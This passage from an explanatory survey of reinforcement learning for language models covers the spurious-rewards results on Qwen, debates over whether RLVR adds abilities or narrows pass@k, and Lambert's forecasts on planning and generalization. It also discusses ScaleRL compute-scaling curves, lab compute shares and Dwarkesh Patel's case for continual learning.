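|---|---|---|
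| The correct answer | 24.6 | 28.8 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 | 26.5 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| A wrong answer | 21.2 | 24.6 |
| A box around the final answer, right or wrong | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Chance | 15.8 | 21.4 |

The gain from random rewards grew between the post and the abstract and has not changed since, while the gain from correct rewards rose slightly to 29.1. The random-reward gain is about 74 percent of the correct-reward gain, though the revised paper describes it as nearly matching.

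On average, random rewards should teach a model nothing. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, and when the rewards are random, no answer has better odds than any other. The expected advantage of each answer is therefore zero, whatever it contains:

average update = (average advantage) × (direction that makes the answer more likely) = 0

Any single batch still moves the model, but the moves should cancel out over time.

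*Spurious Rewards* traces the exception to clipping, the rule that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far within a batch. The usual limits on the ratio of new to old probability, 0.8 and 1.2, affect common and rare tokens differently. Suppose the model chooses one token 90 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. If lucky rewards lift the rare token to 2.5 percent, its ratio is 1.25, so further positive rewards have no effect on it, but negative ones still push it down. The common token can't reach the upper limit, because even at 100 percent its ratio would be only 1.11.

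At the lower edge of the band, clipping blocks further decreases instead. If chance lowers the common token's probability to 70 percent, its ratio is 0.78, so negative rewards stop counting while positive ones still raise it. Clipping pulls the rare token back whether it rises or falls too far, but it only corrects the common token upward, so over many batches the model does more of what it already tended to do.

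The team tested this explanation by switching clipping off. Lambert reports that, as they had hoped, the results showed that clipping made the model's favored behavior more common, and that scores rose as it did.

### Why it worked on Qwen

Qwen2.5-Math's favored behavior happened to be useful. Before the training, on about 65 percent of problems, it wrote something like Python code, which it could not run. After training on spurious rewards, the share was above 90 percent, and accuracy rose along with it. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same training, presumably because they had no equally useful habit to strengthen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated a model's choices are, and that a model can also concentrate on mediocre solutions.

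Lambert suspected that Qwen's habit came from Alibaba training the model on problems with the same wording as those in MATH but different numbers. The model kept its accuracy when researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions, and it could predict the output of code to many digits without running it. He concluded that Alibaba had not trained on the test itself but "practically did".

Other researchers put more weight on memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning that test material had leaked into the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and argues that spurious rewards switch it from reasoning to recall. But it identifies memorized questions as those the model got wrong before the training and right afterwards. A question the model had genuinely learned to solve would also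 meet this criterion, so the criterion can't separate the two explanations.

Chandak and colleagues doubt the size of the gains. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than those from Alibaba or standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly. An untrained model can lose points because it formats its answer in a way the grader can't read, runs out of tokens, or samples at an unsuitable temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Better prompts and settings can recover those points without training.

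If a paper reports that training raised a score from 50 to 70, but a better prompt alone would have raised it to 63, then training added only 7 of the 20 points. The critics acknowledge that the comparison is not always fair to the papers, because some of Alibaba's scores come from prompts that include worked examples. Still, their explanation fits the experiment's results, in which rewarding the model only for putting a box around its answer raised scores by 16 to 20 points.

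The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the 21.4-point figure but accepts that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards without reflecting "genuine capability improvements". It recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random reward as a control. The critique doesn't refute the shift toward code reasoning, since a misread answer can't explain why the model started to write differently.

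### New abilities or better odds

Lambert took these results as support for what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, which holds that post-training draws out useful behavior the base model already has. He asked whether RLVR is so special if "all we need to do is make Qwen write code more."

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a similar idea on models trained with correct rewards. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, then

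pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. After RLVR, it solves the first in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6 to 40 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

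Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to be the cause.

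Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one valid chain of thought. The sample is tiny, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a guessed program will almost never pass all the tests.

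There is thus fairly good evidence that RLVR narrowed what these models could solve, but it is weaker evidence about how useful they are. Someone who asks a model one question wants one good answer, and 256 attempts help only if there is a way to recognize the right one. On long tasks, greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from about 12 to 82 percent.

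The result also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning going beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would do so, and suggested better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction. They also found that a Qwen model trained on R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Qwen therefore learned something new from R1's solutions, but the experiment can't show whether R1 got it from reinforcement learning or from its own, much larger base model.

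*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) opposes the idea of a fixed ceiling. A curriculum orders the training problems, typically from easy to hard. This could plausibly help because practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on a hard one. If that rate rises from practically zero to 1 percent, a group of 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one success for GRPO to reinforce.

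Lambert argued in May 2025 that academic experiments were too small to settle the question. He guessed that post-training had used 1 to 3 percent of o1's total computation and 10 to 30 percent of o3's, probably toward the low end, but said he had no firm evidence for either figure. He did not think elicitation could explain the way o3 searched for information, which he had never seen a language model do before. He expected that, with enough computation, reinforcement learning would teach models new behavior as well as strengthen what they already had.

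## June 2025 to December 2026: scaling reinforcement learning and forecasting its reach

Lambert's hopes for larger training runs rested partly on an argument he made in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. In the Interconnects post *Why reasoning models will generalize*, he predicted that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get better at other tasks.

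Lambert argued that a chain of thought suits the way a language model works because it lets the model handle a problem in small pieces and keep the intermediate results in text that it can read back. This is not specific to mathematics, so he expected training on better chains to help with many kinds of work. He also argued, more practically, that the training teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, which is useful nearly everywhere.

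He thought that within three years reasoning models would be superhuman where answers can be checked. They would also beat ordinary models in many fields where answers can't be checked, and on most other tasks they would be somewhat better but cost more to run.

He already had some evidence. OpenAI had trained reasoning models to apply its safety policies, and the behavior carried over to unfamiliar situations. R1 had reached the top of a leaderboard for creative writing and humor.

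OpenAI had trained directly on safety, with a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek had used general requests in two of R1's four stages. Both had applied the method to new subjects, but neither example shows that a skill carries over to subjects outside the training, such as from mathematics to writing jokes. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) reports weaknesses in this kind of transfer. Models trained with existing reinforcement learning methods scored well on benchmarks but struggled with shifts in the data, changes in difficulty and counterfactual versions of problems.

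### Four abilities and a four-hour forecast

By June 2025, Lambert was asking what reasoning models still lacked. Interconnects' *A taxonomy for next-generation reasoning models* lists four abilities, in the order he thought developers should tackle them:

- Skills: solving a self-contained problem, such as a competition question.
- Calibration: judging how hard a problem is and not overthinking an easy one.
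- Strategy: choosing a good overall plan.
- Abstraction: breaking the plan into parts that the model can solve.

RLVR had already given models the skills. Companies mostly left calibration to their customers, who could switch reasoning on or off or limit how long a model thought. In *Thinking, Searching, and Acting* (Interconnects, September 2025), Lambert compared o3 and xAI's Grok 4 to a dog determined to chase its goal indefinitely, while Claude 4 searched a bit less well but almost always answered sooner. He considered calibration less urgent than planning, his word for strategy and abstraction together, because overthinking makes a model slow and expensive but seldom stops it from completing the task.

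Bad planning can stop a model from finishing a long task. A model that starts a long answer in the wrong direction often can't recover. If it takes on too much at once, it makes no progress, and if it divides the work into pieces that are too small, it runs out of time. Lambert imagined models splitting jobs of several days into pieces that take a minute or two, or 10,000 to 100,000 tokens each. A job with 16 hours of model time would then have about 480 two-minute pieces. Even if each piece succeeded 99 percent of the time, all 480 would succeed in less than 1 percent of attempts, so the model would need to notice failures and revise its plan. It would also need a good running summary to avoid repeating finished work.

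o3 had some of this. It could find a fact that appeared on perhaps one page of the web, but it failed when Lambert asked it to compare everything available on a subject.

Lambert's forecast refers to a chart from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. He predicted that better planning would take models from one-hour tasks to tasks of four hours or more, starting in 2026. He thought developers would first have to write good examples of planning, as he believed OpenAI had done with the earliest reasoning chains for o1, and then refine the behavior with reinforcement learning. He didn't expect planning to emerge just from training on difficult tasks.

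### Three ways to go further

Five days later, in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert asked how far that refinement could go. In current training, a model wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. People were now discussing projects that would need 1 million to 100 million tokens in a single episode, with many rounds of tool use before any reward. He described three routes and thought their chances of success differed widely.

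The safest option was to continue with RLVR, adding data and subjects without any major new algorithm. Lambert expected companies to start fewer pretraining runs and let reinforcement learning run for longer. They could then take a copy of the model partway through, add preference and safety training, and release it, so customers would get more frequent updates.

A more ambitious route was to train on tasks where the reward arrives only after hours or days, such as scientific experiments or robotics. Lambert leaned slightly toward pessimism about this. The argument in favor is that deep learning tends to work once engineers solve the practical problems. One problem is that long tasks finish at different times, so the model must learn from attempts made by older versions of itself. Another is that training must use a single score at the end to improve millions of tokens. But researchers had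 once thought that mathematics would require a score for every step, and simple outcome rewards had worked better. Reinforcement learning also suits training across several data centers, because the machines need to exchange updates less often than in pretraining.

Lambert objected that reinforcement learning needs many attempts at similar problems. Robotics researchers get these attempts from simulators that run in parallel, yet end-to-end reinforcement learning is still not the leading way to train robots. Slow real-world experiments allow far fewer attempts. A sparse reward also leaves more room for over-optimization, since the model can change many intermediate steps in ways that are hard to detect.

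Lambert found further support in Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI said it had trained the product on "real-world tasks requiring browser and Python tool use", using the methods behind o1. He inferred that reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable at the component tasks, and that OpenAI had obtained the long projects by prompting the model and letting it run for longer. OpenAI's phrase is weak evidence for this, because it could just as well describe complete research assignments. His stronger argument is that people disagree about which of two long reports is better, so training on whole reports would be more like RLHF than like training on answers that can be checked.

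The last route was continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters while people use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued that current AI lacked this crucial part of human intelligence. Lambert considered continual learning a "dice roll" because it would require an unexpected scientific breakthrough, whereas reasoning models had come from pushing an already promising idea, the chain of thought, 10 or 100 times harder.

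Lambert also wasn't sure that anyone should want models that learn continually from their users. Feeds like TikTok's already learn this way and can work out a person's interests within minutes. A company-owned chatbot that did the same would combine a stronger optimizer with private conversations, which Lambert called "a technology I don't even want to try". He preferred a model that looks up past chats without changing its parameters or, later, one that learns on the user's own device. His objection is mainly about who controls the feedback and what they want from it, so it would apply less to a model that learns a company's filing system.

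### Predicting where a training run will end

For the safest route, the practical question was which version of RLVR deserved a very large run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, offered a way to choose before paying for the whole run. They fitted this curve to the early part of training:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

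C is the computation used so far, and R_C is the average share of correct answers at that point. R_0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The table compares two hypothetical recipes that both start at 0.30, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches its midpoint at 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.52 but reaches its midpoint at 800 GPU-hours.

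| GPU-hours | Higher ceiling | Faster start |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 8,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 32,000 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Someone who stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe. With the first recipe, raising computation from 2,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours adds 9 percentage points, but quadrupling it again adds about 4.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and a collection of mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems, had the model answer each 16 times at every check, and fitted the curves to those scores. For the longest run, they fitted the curve on the first 50,000 GPU-hours and trained to 100,000. The final scores closely followed the prediction. The run was large for a published experiment, since DeepSeek had used about 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, though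 on older chips.

Some mundane choices mattered, such as how precisely the model's last layer was calculated. To save time, developers use one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can spoil it. Calculating the last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. In the finished recipe, called ScaleRL, undoing the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still worsened a larger model's results.

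ScaleRL also reduces the time GPUs spend idle. Normally, GPUs that finish their answers early wait until the longest answer in the batch is done. ScaleRL keeps giving them new questions and updates the model in the middle of an answer. In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Lambert wrote that such techniques can make training more than four times as fast, cutting a four-day wait for a result to one day.

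Lambert called the paper the first definitive work on scaling reinforcement learning, but he didn't think it had found a counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining. Those laws relate computation to the error in predicting text, and developers use them to choose a model's size and the amount of data before a training run that they can't test in advance. The paper's curves start from a particular model and set of problems, and they help a developer get the most out of that model, mainly by showing which algorithm to keep running.

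These forecasts can't show which model or problems to start with. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Lambert suspected that the study's problems were too easy, because his team had found that an 8-billion-parameter model could solve most problems of this kind after simple supervised finetuning on written-out reasoning. The study included no tasks lasting hours.

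The 1,000 test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. An accurate curve therefore predicts how well a model will learn that kind of problem, but not whether it will improve at anything else. An average score cannot settle the dispute over whether RLVR adds new abilities.

### What the laboratories did

Lambert (2025), in a talk also called *A Taxonomy for Next-Generation Reasoning Models*, suggested that post-training might come to use about as much computation as pretraining. This turned out to be too cautious. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, pretraining fell from 67 percent of computation in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5 to 55 percent. The figures for the later quarters are projections,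 but a small error could not explain a reversal this large.

A larger share of the computation doesn't translate directly into a larger share of the progress. Some of it goes to language models that grade answers no program can check, and long attempts use a lot of memory. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit major capability gains to the growth of reinforcement learning. They were defending a prediction they had made the previous June, and they acknowledge that pretraining was also improving.

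The training recipes make it hard to isolate the cause of a model's improvement. Lambert describes a practice that spread in 2026, in which developers train a specialist model for each subject and then merge the specialists into one. To merge them, they have the final model write answers and train it to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token. DeepSeek V4, among others, was built this way. In June 2026, Interconnects outlined a different recipe for Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, which used three specialist runs of reinforcement learning, then supervised finetuning on the specialists' reasoning, then a final run of reinforcement learning. If the finished model is better at software, the improvement comes from some mixture of the base model, the copied reasoning and the rewards.

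Microsoft AI has also disclosed how long its training episodes last. The figures in Lambert's slides come from a million episodes on one day of a production run. A turn is one round in which the model acts and gets a result back.

| Type of problem | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
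| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Lambert estimates that the longer episodes probably run to millions of tokens, the lower end of the range he doubted in June 2025. He adds that Microsoft isn't at the frontier, so the leading companies may well train on longer tasks.

This counts only partly against his pessimism. If a developer waited for every attempt to finish, it could fit about 200 rounds of seven-minute problems into a day but only 15 rounds of 93-minute ones, so the engineering must have improved a good deal. But a developer can copy a software project a thousand times and test every copy, while a two-day laboratory experiment is much harder to repeat. It is also unclear from the durations whether Microsoft gave a single score at the end or scores along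 the way.

The episodes give some indirect support to the forecast of four-hour tasks. With outcome rewards, a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so models trained this way must sometimes complete tasks that take them an hour and a half. However, METR measures how long a task takes a human expert, not the model, so the two times can't be compared directly. Completing longer tasks also wouldn't prove Lambert right about planning, because better base models and better software for managing a model's context would have the same effect.

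### A narrower view of generalization

In late 2026, Lambert gave less weight to skills that transfer without targeted training. In *Interconnects* on October 28, Lambert (2026) wrote that many training gains come from practice environments that closely resemble the tests. An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools and checks the model works with. To keep up across several fields, a company has to build or buy environments for each.

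Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the problem. In October 2026 it ranked about fourth on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Days later the firm released a new version of the index with a greater share of office work and science, and eight closed models ranked above Kimi. Florian Brand, who hosts a podcast with Lambert, suggested that Moonshot's training favored tasks with a clear goal over tasks in which the model must first explore. Lambert thinks the old index made models like Kimi look better than they were. The change in rank could reflect narrow training or the new mix of tasks, but it shows how much a claim about general ability depends on which tasks are chosen. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) had similarly objected in April to treating the gap between open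 and closed models as one number.

Lambert still considers reinforcement learning important. At the end of November, in a post about his recent talks, he wrote that post-training had become the "core lever" of frontier progress in just 18 months. He also listed scaling laws for reinforcement learning among the questions researchers have badly neglected, a year after he had praised ScaleRL as a first step.

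### Work that nobody can replay

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that more environments will be enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), he says the labs are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to solve problems. He grants that this training has let models handle longer and more ambitious work, but he thinks a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point.

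Patel's example is computer use. It's easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop, yet progress has been slower than in programming. A developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. Building a replica of the site solves the problem but takes a lot of work. Patel expects models to become good enough at programming to build the replicas themselves, so he doesn't consider computer use a lasting obstacle. He also admits that progress has been slow for other reasons, including a shortage of good visual training data.

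It is harder to train a model to start a business or win an election. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. Using language models to grade answers only partly solves this, because a grader can judge whether a campaign plan is persuasive but can't observe the votes.

Lambert had raised much the same difficulty in June 2025, when he wrote that harder problems allow fewer parallel attempts. Patel's remedy is for models to learn from their work after release, which Lambert would rather not allow. Patel argues that a longer memory within one session is not enough. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, or roughly 320 gigabytes for a million tokens, and it loses everything it has learned when the session ends.

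One method he favors is on-policy self-distillation. After a week on a job, the model has a long context full of corrections and local knowledge, and it predicts the right next step better than a fresh copy would. Developers then train the fresh copy to match those predictions, token by token. This needs no verifier and gives much more feedback than a single score at the end. It does require the experienced model to have learned the right lessons, because the training would also make any bad habit it picked up permanent.

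Patel thinks that by the end of 2027 models could be improving mainly through such experience. The examples so far are much narrower. The code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor learns from its users, but it takes more than 400 million requests a day just to teach it which suggestions programmers accept. Patel says nobody has yet shown a model that learns different lessons from different users in this way, because a single person's sessions contain too little data.
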